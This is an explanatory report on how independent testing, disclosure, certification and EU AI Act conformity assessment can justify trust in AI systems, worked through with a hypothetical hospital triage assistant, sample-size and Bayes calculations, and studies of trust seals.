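# Independent Testing and Disclosure as Grounds for Trust in AI Systems

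## Trust, verification and the companies behind an AI system

Independent testing of an AI system means that someone other than its maker examines what the system does and reports the result. Disclosure means that the companies behind the system say what went into it and what they know about its behaviour. People who buy, regulate or live with AI systems can rarely check a company's claims about them, and both testing and disclosure have become popular proposals for giving people grounds to trust AI despite this difficulty. In the United States, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) found calls for outside assessment from industry and in state laws, federal bills and executive action.

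A hypothetical hospital buys a triage assistant, software that reads arriving patients' descriptions of their symptoms and suggests who needs a doctor at once. The vendor rented another company's frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) through a cloud service and adapted it with its own medical data. The vendor claims that the assistant misses fewer than 2 in 100 urgent cases. If 5,000 urgent patients arrive in a year, the assistant would overlook fewer than 100 of them at the claimed rate, but 300 if the true rate is 6 in 100. The hospital could not tell from the sales brochure whether the claimed rate is correct.

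### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trust*, a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. The hospital's managers and nurses may have confidence in the assistant, but their confidence doesn't change its miss rate, which is a property of the assistant. Trust is also usually trust to do a particular thing. A model that writes excellent discharge letters may be bad at assessing chest pain. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) applies this idea to software by defining a system's trustworthiness in relation to a target task.

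Some philosophers would object to the idea of trusting software. Annette Baier held that trust can end in betrayal, but mere reliance can end only in disappointment, as when an alarm clock breaks. On her view, the hospital relies on the assistant and trusts the people who made and sold it. This distinction fits the subject of this report reasonably well, since the claims in dispute come from companies.

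Trust is justified when it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trusted party is in fact trustworthy. A hospital that believes a vendor's brochure has well-grounded trust if the product happens to be sound and the advertised figure accurate, but only by luck. A hospital that relies on a forged test report that looks careful has justified trust in a bad product. Outside testing mainly helps justify trust. It does not improve the assistant, although a vendor that expects a test may fix a few things beforehand.

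Researchers who study how people use machines call the aim "calibrated trust", meaning that users' confidence matches what the system can and cannot do. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) takes the term from earlier work by Lee and See. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes two ways trust can fail to match trustworthiness. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when nurses stop rechecking patients whom the assistant marks as able to wait. If nurses trust the system too little, the result is disuse, and they ignore good warnings.

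Trust should match how reliable the system is, which sometimes means trusting it less. If an outside test finds that the assistant misses 6 cases in 100, the hospital should trust it less than it did, and the test has been useful. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a similar argument about British public institutions in her Reith Lectures for the BBC. O'Neill (2002) argued in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that more trust was the wrong goal, and that people need the means to place trust with judgement and to refuse it.

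*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* also counts a user's trust as warranted if it would change when the system was made more or less trustworthy. The hospital's trust in the brochure fails this condition, because the brochure would read the same whether the rate was 2 in 100 or 6 in 100. A properly run test on real cases would probably give different results for the two rates, and most of the argument for testing follows from that.

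Testing never fully replaces trust, because a hospital that stops relying on the vendor's word starts relying on the tester's. A critic could object that testing replaces trust and so cannot be a ground for it. This is partly right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the more closely one person monitors another, the less the word "trust" fits, and O'Neill goes further, saying that nobody needs trust where there is proof. But O'Neill also asks whether auditors, like everyone else, are trustworthy. Relying on the tester instead of the vendor is worthwhile only if the hospital has better reasons to trust the tester.

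### Who checks, and what the check is called

The terms for these checks are older than AI and come from the trade in ordinary goods. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from the two main international standards bodies, classifies checks by the interest of whoever performs them. The provider performs a first-party check, as when the vendor tests its own assistant. Someone with a user's interest in the product performs a second-party check, as when the hospital runs the assistant on its old cases. A third-party check is performed by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest, such as a laboratory that neither sells nor uses the product.

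A consultant who works on the vendor's behalf and under its control still counts as a first party. The glossary lists consumer protection regulators as an example of the second party, because they represent users. Third parties have no interest in the sale but do have a financial interest in the assessment, according to training slides from NIST, the American standards agency.

Writers on AI use the labels more loosely. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines the second party as the other side of a contract, or someone that side hires, and records a disagreement over whether a consultant paid by the audited company is a third party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts the developer's contractors as second parties and reserves "third party" for organisations with no contract at all. A consultancy that the vendor pays could therefore be a first, second or third party, depending on the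 source. The safest usage is the plain one, in which the first party makes the system, the second is its customer, and the third is an outsider with no stake in the sale. Anyone who sees "third-party tested" in a sales document should still ask who paid for the testing and who decided what to test.

The terms for different checks cause as much confusion as the terms for the people who carry them out. An *evaluation* tests what a system does. For example, someone might run the triage assistant on 1,000 past cases with known outcomes and count the urgent ones it missed. An *audit* is a structured check of claims, systems or practices against criteria set in advance, and it ends in a reported conclusion. An auditor of the triage vendor would ask how the vendor picked those 1,000 cases, whether it dropped any awkward ones, and whether it tested the same version it sells. *Frontier AI Auditing*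 (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses "assessment" for all such checks and "verification" for confirming that one specific claim is true.

*Certification* is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard, for example a certificate that the assistant satisfies a standard for medical software. When the vendor issues the statement itself, the glossary calls it a declaration, though "self-certification" is the more familiar name. According to the StandardsPortal of the American National Standards Institute, a maker, a buyer or an independent laboratory may test a product, but only a third party may certify it. *Accreditation* attests that the certifier is competent and impartial. It is still limited for AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found some certificates of competence in AI assurance on the market, but none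 from an organisation accredited by the national accreditation service.

A certificate also covers only what its standard covers. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) gives the example of a coffee pot. A standard for cord safety doesn't cover the heating element, so a buyer learns little about whether the whole pot is safe. Similarly, a certificate for the triage vendor's data security would not reduce uncertainty about the miss rate.

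*Assurance* is the justified confidence that these activities should give the people who rely on them, such as the hospital board after it has read an audit report. The UK government uses the same word for the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating trustworthiness, so the meaning depends on the document. *Disclosure* requires no check by anyone. If the vendor tells the hospital which model it built on, that is a disclosure whether or not the hospital can use the information. In *AI System Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration values disclosure mainly for what it contributes to accountability, and treats critical evaluation as an essential tool for turning information into accountability.

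The standards glossary also distinguishes verification, which confirms something that has already happened, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. The vendor's claim, "misses fewer than 2 in 100", could be a result from a test the vendor ran last spring or a prediction of what will happen in this hospital next winter, and the hospital is paying for the prediction.

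### From data supplier to patient

The vendor is only one of several companies whose work reaches the patient. Some researchers call this arrangement the AI supply chain, and others call it the AI value chain. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 large model providers and extracted business relationships from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and company blog posts. They found about 9,700 organisations. The relationships they mapped look more like a network than a chain, and a single firm can be a cloud provider, a model developer and an application seller at once. The map is incomplete because private deals leave no public trace.

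For practical purposes, people still divide the network of companies behind an AI system into stages. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has written guidance for companies that develop and use AI. According to the law firm Freshfields, it addresses suppliers of inputs (data, hardware, cloud computing, investment), companies that help build and run AI systems, and companies that use them.

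The triage assistant's supply chain begins with data suppliers, which gather text and images and pay people to label them. Chip makers and cloud firms supply the computing. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), nearly every AI deployment depends on products from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The developer trains the model. The vendor, or *downstream provider*, then adapts it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) treats fine-tuning as joint production, in which the downstream firm contributes data and expertise and the upstream firm contributes the model and the computing to alter it. The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The patient comes last and has probably signed no agreement with any of the companies upstream.

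Each of them knows something that the next one cannot see.

| Party | What it knows | What the next party cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Where the material came from, who labelled it and how carefully | The developer receives labels without the doubts behind them |
| Developer | The training data, the failed tests, the known weaknesses | The cloud service and the vendor get a working model and whatever the developer publishes |
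| Cloud service | Which version of the model it is running, and when that changes | The vendor gets answers and may not notice a new version |
| Vendor | How it adapted the model, which test cases it used and which it left out | The hospital gets a product and one figure |
| Hospital | Its own mix of patients, how often nurses overrule the assistant | The patient may see only a place in the queue |
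| Patient | The symptoms, and what happened after going home | The hospital finds out only if the patient comes back or someone asks |

The gap between developer and vendor is the best documented. A developer usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's tests, limits and safeguards, but developers vary in how much they reveal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they make public, reported that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two averages are not fully comparable because the 2025 edition added companies and indicators, but the paper does describe a decline. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies revealed least about. A vendor needs information about the training data to know what its product has learned from.

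*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capability as a credence good, the economists' term for something whose quality the buyer cannot readily judge, sometimes even after using it. Buyers therefore rely on published test scores. Regulators are not much better placed, since they act on public scores, audits, incident reports and press coverage, and do not observe the capability itself. Experience with the assistant helps the hospital less than one might hope, because while some patients wrongly sent to wait will get visibly worse in the waiting room, others will go home or to another hospital and never be counted.

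The vendor's figure would be misleading if the test cases had also been in the model's training data, because the model might then have reproduced answers from that data instead of assessing symptoms. Researchers call this contamination, and the model's developer is best placed to rule it out. The figure would mean little if the test patients were unlike this hospital's patients, and checking that requires comparing the vendor's records with the hospital's. It could also be out of date if the model behind the cloud service has changed since the test. The vendor cannot settle any of these points from its own files, so even an honest vendor can make a false claim. O'Neill regards deception as the real enemy of trust and thinks honest error is much less serious. That seems right as a judgment of character, but a missed heart attack harms the patient just as much when the vendor's error was honest.

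Some argue that every company in the chain should answer for its own part. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) gives the example of finance, where a payroll processor provides audited reports on its work to the firms that depend on it, and relies on other firms' reports in turn. Brundage and colleagues conclude, more strictly, that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying model has been audited too. A reasonable reply is that the hospital could run the finished assistant on its own past cases and count the misses, without knowing what is inside. That would be good evidence, perhaps the best the hospital could get by itself, but it would apply only to the version tested and the kinds of patient in its files. The next model update could make the results invalid without anyone at the hospital knowing.

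### What the hospital has to settle

It is hard to find someone to check a vendor's claims who has both access to its records and no reason to flatter its product. Brundage and colleagues describe this problem for frontier developers, whose statements draw on inside access but lack credibility, while third parties often lack the access to judge the risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology also warns that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

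The hospital also needs to know what each supplier must tell the next, because the vendor can hardly warn it of a model change that the cloud service never announced. But requiring suppliers to disclose everything would fail too. According to O'Neill, people place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to a particular source and check it. A mass of documents that nobody can check doesn't let them do this.

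The cheapest option is to accept the vendor's word. That is surely enough for software that books meeting rooms. Even for triage, the case is better than it sounds, because the vendor knows its product, outside tests cost money and time, and, as NTIA points out, consumer protection law already offers remedies against false commercial claims. But the vendor has a strong interest in the number coming out below 2, and it may not know whether it does.

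## Why a checkable claim gives better grounds for trust

The argument for having someone check the triage vendor's figure has five steps:

1. A hospital cannot see how safe the assistant is before buying it, and may not find out afterwards.
2. A vendor sells more by overstating safety.
3. An unchecked statement therefore carries little information, because vendors of good and bad products would make the same one.
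4. A check by someone other than the vendor restores some of that information.
5. Hospitals should therefore trust a vendor's claims in proportion to how well someone has checked them.

Long before anyone sold AI, economists worked out what happens when buyers cannot see quality. Whether checks solve the problem is more open to dispute, because a check can measure the wrong thing or be done carelessly.

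### Hidden quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, described a problem with selling second-hand cars. Someone who has owned a car for a while knows whether it is good, but a buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price. The owner of a good car can't get what it is worth and tends to keep it, which leaves mostly bad cars for sale.

In one version of Akerlof's model, the market disappears. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should change hands. At a price of 1, however, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so a buyer values them at 0.75 on average and won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, and the average quality falls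 again. At any price *p*, average quality is *p*/2 and the average car is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is less than *p*. Nobody trades, although both sides would gain from trading if buyers could see each car's quality.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called Akerlof's article probably the most important contribution to the economics of information.

Vendors of triage software are in a similar position to the car owners. One vendor spends a year testing its product on real cases and fixing the faults it finds, while another spends the year on its sales material. Hospitals that can't tell the two products apart will pay about the same for both, so the careful vendor never recovers the cost of its testing. Akerlof observed that in such markets good quality raises the average, which rewards sellers as a group but hardly benefits the seller who supplied it. Dishonesty therefore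 harms honest firms as well as cheated buyers, because it drives those firms out of business.

The comparison with cars is imperfect because Akerlof's sellers know the quality of what they are selling, whereas a triage vendor may not know its own miss rate. In the same article, Akerlof showed that trade goes ahead when buyers and sellers share the same estimates of quality, even rough ones. This may partly explain why hospitals buy AI products at all. But this shared ignorance doesn't help patients, and it gives the vendor a reason not to look too closely. A vendor that finds a miss rate of 6 in 100 has to fix the product, admit the figure or hide it, but it can avoid that choice and keep using the same brochure if it never measures.

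AI's faults are also harder to notice than a car's. A bad car breaks down in front of its owner, but many of the assistant's mistakes happen out of the hospital's sight. This weakens the remedies Akerlof listed, which included guarantees and brand names. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets an unhappy customer punish the seller by buying elsewhere. For a lot of software, these are good enough alternatives to outside testing. But the hospital can claim on a guarantee, or drop a brand, only after someone has counted the patients the assistant missed.

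People don't reliably notice a bad AI product by using it. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar et al., 2024) gave participants transcripts of a game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants earned money for picking the honest one, and after guessing they could switch to an AI adviser's answer. The researchers built the advisers from GPT-4's right and wrong answers. The worst adviser was right 20% of the time and the best 60%, compared with 33% for blind guessing. People who had the worst adviser and didn't know it ended up less accurate than they had been alone. When the researchers disclosed its accuracy, people relied on it less and their accuracy no longer fell. Disclosure made no difference to people with the best adviser, because they already expected AI to be good at the task.

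The accuracy figure was therefore most useful to people with a bad product. It was also true, and participants had no particular reason to doubt it, whereas a hospital has reason to doubt an accuracy figure in a sales brochure.

### From a promise to a claim someone can test

The best-known proposal for dealing with that doubt is *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage, Avin and dozens of colleagues from OpenAI, Google, universities and research institutes. By then, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether anyone kept to them. The report urged developers to go beyond principles and make verifiable claims, which it defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. It compared this to flying, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the technology, laws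 and institutions behind it, not because of the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

Developers' usual statements are far from checkable. One example from Brundage and colleagues is a promise to act "in a way that aligns with society's interests", which no test could refute.

They used "verification" more loosely than computer scientists often do. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has some property, given certain assumptions. Nobody can formally prove that an assistant recognises heart attacks, because no mathematical definition covers all the ways a frightened person might describe one. Evidence can only make most claims about AI more or less likely.

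The report recommended ten mechanisms for producing such evidence, grouped under institutions, software and hardware. The right-hand column below shows how each applies to the triage assistant.

| Kind | Mechanism | What it could help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Third-party auditing | Whether the vendor chose its test cases fairly |
| Institutional | Red-team exercises, in which people attack a system to find its flaws | Whether a patient can talk the assistant into a better place in the queue |
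| Institutional | Bounties for people who report bias or safety flaws | Whether it misses more urgent cases among some groups of patients |
| Institutional | Sharing of incidents | Whether it has already failed at other hospitals |
| Software | Audit trails, which record how a company built and used a system | Which version assessed a patient who later died |
| Software | Interpretability, the study of why a model gives the answers it does | Whether it responds to symptoms or to something irrelevant, such as spelling |
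| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Whether training exposes patients' records |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Whether patient data stays protected on rented computers |
| Hardware | Precise measurement of computing power | How much computing went into the underlying model |
| Hardware | Computing power for academic researchers | Whether people outside the industry can repeat a developer's results |

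Auditing matters most for the hospital's question about missed patients, but Brundage and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet established best practices for auditing AI. They recommended only that interested parties set up a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits.

The sentence "our assistant is safe" shows how much work a verifiable claim takes. Nobody could prove it false, because the vendor can always reply that a missed patient was not what it meant by safety. To make the claim verifiable, the vendor has to define its terms, set a threshold, name the conditions under which the claim holds, give someone access to the evidence, and accept a cost if it turns out to be wrong. A version that does all this might read:

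> Version 3.1 of the assistant rates fewer than 2 in 100 adults who need a doctor within ten minutes as "can wait". Two emergency doctors review the full record after discharge to judge who needed a doctor that soon. The assistant rates no more than 30 in 100 adults who can wait as urgent. Both figures apply to patients who describe their symptoms in English at this hospital. A tester chosen by the hospital may run the assistant on records the vendor has never seen and publish the result. If either figure proves wrong, the vendor will refund the year's fee and tell its other customers.

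Most of the claim's value comes from its routine details. The version number matters because an update could change the assistant overnight. The two doctors prevent the vendor from deciding afterwards that a missed patient had not been urgent. Without the second figure, the claim would be nearly worthless, since an assistant that marked every patient as urgent would never miss one. The condition about English narrows the claim, so a hospital with many Polish-speaking patients would know that the claim does not cover them.

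Any vendor can print "under 2 in 100" for free, but promising a refund if the figure is wrong is likely to cost a vendor with a bad product more than one with a good product. A vendor's willingness to make that promise is therefore a little evidence that the product is good. The evidence is weaker if the vendor has never measured the rate or expects nobody to run the test.

A test result supports a claim only if an argument connects them. Brundage and colleagues borrowed a method from nuclear power and aviation that separates claims, evidence, and the arguments that link the two. In the hospital's case, the claim is a miss rate under 2 in 100 next winter, the evidence is a test on last year's records, and the argument is that next winter's patients will resemble last year's. If a new clinic opens nearby and takes the easy cases, that argument will fail even though the evidence is still sound.

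### How many patients the test needs

The smallest test that could support "under 2%" with 95% confidence uses 149 urgent cases and finds no miss in any of them. The calculation starts by supposing that the claim is false, though only just, and that the assistant misses exactly 2 urgent patients in 100. Its chance of catching any one of them is 0.98. Its chance of catching two in a row is 0.98 × 0.98, and its chance of catching 149 in a row is 0.98 multiplied by itself 149 times:

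0.98^149 ≈ 0.049

An assistant that misses 2% or more would therefore get through 149 cases without a miss less than 5% of the time, which is what "95% confidence" means here. With 148 cases, the probability at a 2% miss rate is 5.03%, just above the limit. An assistant that misses 6% would get through 149 cases without a miss about once in 10,000 attempts, so even this small test separates the two rates the hospital is most worried about.

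Getting enough cases is the easy part, since a hospital with 5,000 urgent patients a year sees 149 of them in about eleven days. All 149 have to be urgent. If the tester took 149 arrivals of every kind and only 15 were urgent, finding no misses would only support a claim that the miss rate is under about 18%. The cases also have to be representative, which in practice means drawing them at random from all the patients the claim covers. A sample from eleven days in January, for example, would include a lot of flu. If the vendor picked the cases, the calculation would not support any limit on the miss rate.

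An honest vendor can also easily fail the test. A product that misses 1 patient in 100 satisfies the claim comfortably, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 149 cases without a miss. The hospital could decide in advance to allow one miss, but would then need 236 cases. A test that passes a 1-in-100 product about 95% of the time and a 2-in-100 product only about 5% of the time needs roughly 1,500 urgent cases, with two doctors reading each record. That is a considerable expense, but a vendor may reasonably object to a cheaper test.

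### How far a check should move the buyer

A 95% confidence level means that a bad product would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the claim is true. That probability also depends on how likely the hospital thought the claim was before the test, and Bayes' rule combines this prior belief with the test result.

Suppose 1,000 vendors make the same claim, and it is true for 700 of them. A hospital that picks a vendor at random has a 70% chance of picking one whose claim is true. Suppose also that when vendors test themselves, 98% of the true claims pass and so do 85% of the false ones, because vendors with poor products tend to choose tests their products can pass. When an outsider does the testing, 95% of the true claims pass, but only 30% of the false ones do.

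| Who tests | True claims that pass, of 700 | False claims that pass, of 300 | Chance that a passing claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | 686 | 255 | 0.73 |
| An outsider | 665 | 90 | 0.88 |

The vendor's own report raises the hospital's confidence in a claim only slightly, from 0.70 to 0.73. A passed outside test raises it to 0.88, because 665 of the 755 claims that pass are true. A failed outside test changes it even more, lowering it to 0.14, because only 14% of the claims that fail are true.

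All of these inputs are invented, and nobody has measured them for triage software. The share of false claims that pass matters most, so an outside test is worth paying for only if the tester is willing and able to fail bad products. If the outside test passed every true claim instead of 95% of them, the result would rise only from 0.88 to 0.89. If it passed 10% of false claims instead of 30%, the result would rise to 0.96. If it passed 85% of false claims, as the vendor does, the result would fall to 0.72, slightly worse than if the hospital had read the vendor's own report.

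The value of an outside test also depends on how confident the hospital already is. A hospital that is 95% sure, perhaps because the vendor has a long and well-documented record, would be 96% sure after a self-report and 98% sure after an outside test. It could reasonably decide not to pay for the outside test.

### Whether openness brings trust

In the Reith Lectures, O'Neill doubted that openness would increase trust, since public institutions had become much more transparent without people trusting them more. Publishing information ends secrecy but doesn't prevent deception, and people who know that everything they write will become public may choose their words more carefully. A large volume of unsorted information can even make deception easier.

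One experiment on AI gives her some support. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated financial adviser. Some were told nothing about its quality, some that a reliable agency had certified it, and some that a mathematical proof showed it would respect their investment preferences. Trust in the adviser hardly differed between these groups, but it changed much more when people heard afterwards whether the investment had succeeded or failed. A proof is about the strongest evidence anyone can have about software, yet it barely affected the trust of people who had no means of following it.

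This is not a serious problem, because the purpose of testing is to match trust to the evidence rather than to raise it. Brundage and colleagues worried about blind rejection of AI as well as blind trust, and their remedy is close to O'Neill's. Her objection does count against a vendor that publishes 4,000 pages and calls itself transparent.

The robo-adviser result also suggests that the evidence is for the people who decide whether to buy a system. A hospital patient will not read a test report, and shouldn't have to, but the hospital's safety officer can read it and refuse to buy. The patient then relies on the officer, which works as long as the officer reads the report.

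### The pull towards easy claims

If hospitals reward claims that someone can check, vendors will offer more of them, starting with the easiest to check. An inspector can confirm in an afternoon that the assistant encrypts its data. Measuring the miss rate requires reviewing between 149 and 1,500 records. Whether nurses lose the habit of judging patients for themselves after two years with the assistant may matter more than encryption or the miss rate, but finding out would take at least two years.

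TRUSTe sold privacy seals for websites to display. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, cites a report that TRUSTe at first required only that a site have a privacy policy, with no substantive requirements. AI labels may have a similar problem. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, found that labels could ease people's worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about model performance were harder to address.

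Defining verifiable claims doesn't stop a buyer from focusing on what can be checked and overlooking other risks, and Brundage and colleagues conceded that some important claims can't be verified. A hospital can avoid this by listing the harms it fears before looking at what the vendor offers, then asking which claim would rule out each one. For some harms, there won't be such a claim. The hospital should then write down "unknown" and decide whether to buy anyway, perhaps for one ward and with closer monitoring. It shouldn't rely on the vendor's assurances instead, because being the only information available doesn't make them more reliable.

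### Seals that mislead

Most people who depend on a check will see only a seal or a label. Edelman compared the membership lists of TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, its rival in the 2000s, with safety data from a firm called SiteAdvisor for about half a million of the most visited sites. SiteAdvisor's automated systems visited websites, entered a new email address in each sign-up form to see how much junk mail arrived, and tested the programs they found for spyware by installing them on virtual computers.

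By this measure, 50 of 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for traffic and type of site, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. The share of TRUSTe members that were untrustworthy also seems to have risen over time. On fuller membership lists, it went from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, assuming that sites had not changed their behaviour in the meantime.

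Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, the same process that fills Akerlof's market with bad cars. Sites with something to hide had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. It relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and collected fees from the sites it certified. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards led it to require any change from a member.

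Edelman also showed that a seal should raise a rational visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones do. In these data, about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with about 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. By the same Bayes calculation as in the hospital example, a visitor who knew those figures should have trusted a site less on seeing the seal.

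BBBOnLine reviewed applicants more strictly, and only 3 of its 287 sites, about 1%, were untrustworthy. This was a lower rate than among uncertified sites, but the difference was not statistically significant. The scheme was also slow, stayed small, and eventually closed to new applicants.

When the finding first circulated, TRUSTe (2006) rejected it, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Neither fact shows that its members were better than non-members. A fairer complaint is that SiteAdvisor measured junk mail and unwanted software, and TRUSTe's privacy seal set no limits on either. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answered that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good practice. The study is therefore better evidence that the seal misled people than that TRUSTe broke its own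 rules.

Several experiments have since tested labels on AI, most of them with invented products. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 128, 232 and 846 people. In the largest, a "trustworthy AI" label raised people's trust in a system's competence by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The effect was much the same for software that screens job applicants as for software that recommends music. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one about 0.3 points less. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 people saw invented smart fridges and voice assistants with randomly assigned red, yellow or green labels. People trusted products with green labels most and those with red labels least. They rated unlabelled products about the same as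 yellow-labelled ones, so a vendor with a red-label product would do better to leave the label off if the law allowed it.

People trusted the products with these labels more, even though no real assessment backed any of them. The evidence that labels raise trust is mixed, however, because Tausch and colleagues found that a certificate had almost no effect. One possible reason they cite is that a label adds little once people already trust a system enough. Where labels do raise trust, nothing in these results suggests that they do so only for products that deserve it.

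Labels may be less effective at deterring people. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with an AI system that tended to flatter them. Explicit warnings lowered their trust in it by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and did not reduce its influence on them. A bare notice that they were talking to an AI had no detectable effect on how they saw it.

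These findings weaken the case for seals more than the case for checking. A seal replaces a claim, a test and a date with a picture, so the buyer loses most of the information needed to verify the claim. A hospital can recover some of that information by asking the issuer what the standard covers, how many applicants failed, and how certified products have performed compared with uncertified ones. An issuer that can't answer the last question doesn't know whether its seal meets Edelman's condition.

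NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) favours making AI companies responsible for proving that their systems perform as claimed. It says voluntary certification can be useful if the process is rigorous and independent enough, but that certifying every AI system is impractical. It also reports a concern that compulsory licensing would protect large companies from new competitors. Any such scheme also depends on its assessors, as the Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* points out. In the hospital's calculation, the assessors determine how many of the 300 false claims get through.

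## Self-certification compared with external assessment

An outside test is usually more useful to the hospital than the vendor's own, but the law often doesn't require one. For many regulated products in Europe, including most toys and household appliances, the maker checks its own product, signs a declaration and starts selling. Other products need a certificate from an outside body before they can be sold. The EU AI Act uses both methods and lets makers assess most kinds of high-risk AI system themselves.

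### The two procedures

The Act treats a system as high-risk if it could seriously affect people's safety or rights, for instance by screening job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. In the hospital's case, that is the triage vendor, not the developer of the underlying model.

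The lighter procedure, called internal control, is a form of self-certification. It comes from Annex VI of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces. The vendor has to:

1. verify that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products, satisfies the Act
2. examine its own technical file and judge whether the assistant meets each requirement
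3. verify that its design process and its plans for monitoring the assistant after sale match the file.

The vendor then signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the symbol that shows a product meets EU rules. The evidence for the declaration is in the technical file, which describes what the assistant is for, how the vendor built and tested it, and its known limits. The vendor must keep the file for ten years and give it to the authorities on request, but nobody outside the company has to read it before the hospital starts using the assistant.

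In the heavier procedure, a notified body does the checking. This is usually a private testing or certification company that a national authority has designated as competent. The steps below follow the European Commission's *Annex VII*:

1. The vendor applies to a notified body of its choice and declares in writing that it hasn't made the same application to another.
2. The notified body assesses the quality management system and gives reasons for its decision.
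3. It examines the technical file, with full access to the training and test data where it needs them.
4. It can demand more evidence or more tests. If the vendor's tests don't satisfy it, it runs its own.
5. If all other reasonable means have failed, it can ask for access to the trained model itself.
6. It issues a certificate or refuses one, with detailed reasons. If the training data caused the refusal, the vendor has to retrain the system before applying again.
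7. Afterwards, it audits the vendor periodically and assesses any change that could affect compliance.

The fourth step is probably the most valuable to the hospital. Under internal control, a vendor that left awkward cases out of its test also decides whether the test was good enough. A notified body can reject the test and run a better one, but it can also accept the vendor's results and issue the certificate without testing any cases itself. The fifth step may not work for the triage assistant, because the vendor rents its model and might have no access to pass on.

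### Which systems need an outside assessor

*Article 43* of the EU AI Act requires internal control, with no notified body, for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Press reports and sales material often state wrongly that every high-risk system needs an outside assessment. The table also includes changes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026.

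| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition (Annex III, point 1) | The provider, if it has fully applied official EU standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
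| AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts (Annex I, Section A) | Either one, depending on the law for that product | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in vehicles, aircraft and, since the 2026 amendments, machinery (Annex I, Section B) | Either one, under the product's own law; most of the AI Act doesn't apply | Depends on the product's own law |

The rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendments also make clear that a manufacturer doesn't need an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the law on lifts or toys lets a manufacturer assess its own product by following official standards, the manufacturer keeps that option as long as it also follows official standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements.

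Most of those standards don't exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. If the others are still missing in December 2027, and the Commission hasn't issued specifications to replace them, providers of biometric systems will have to use a notified body. For police, immigration and asylum systems, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

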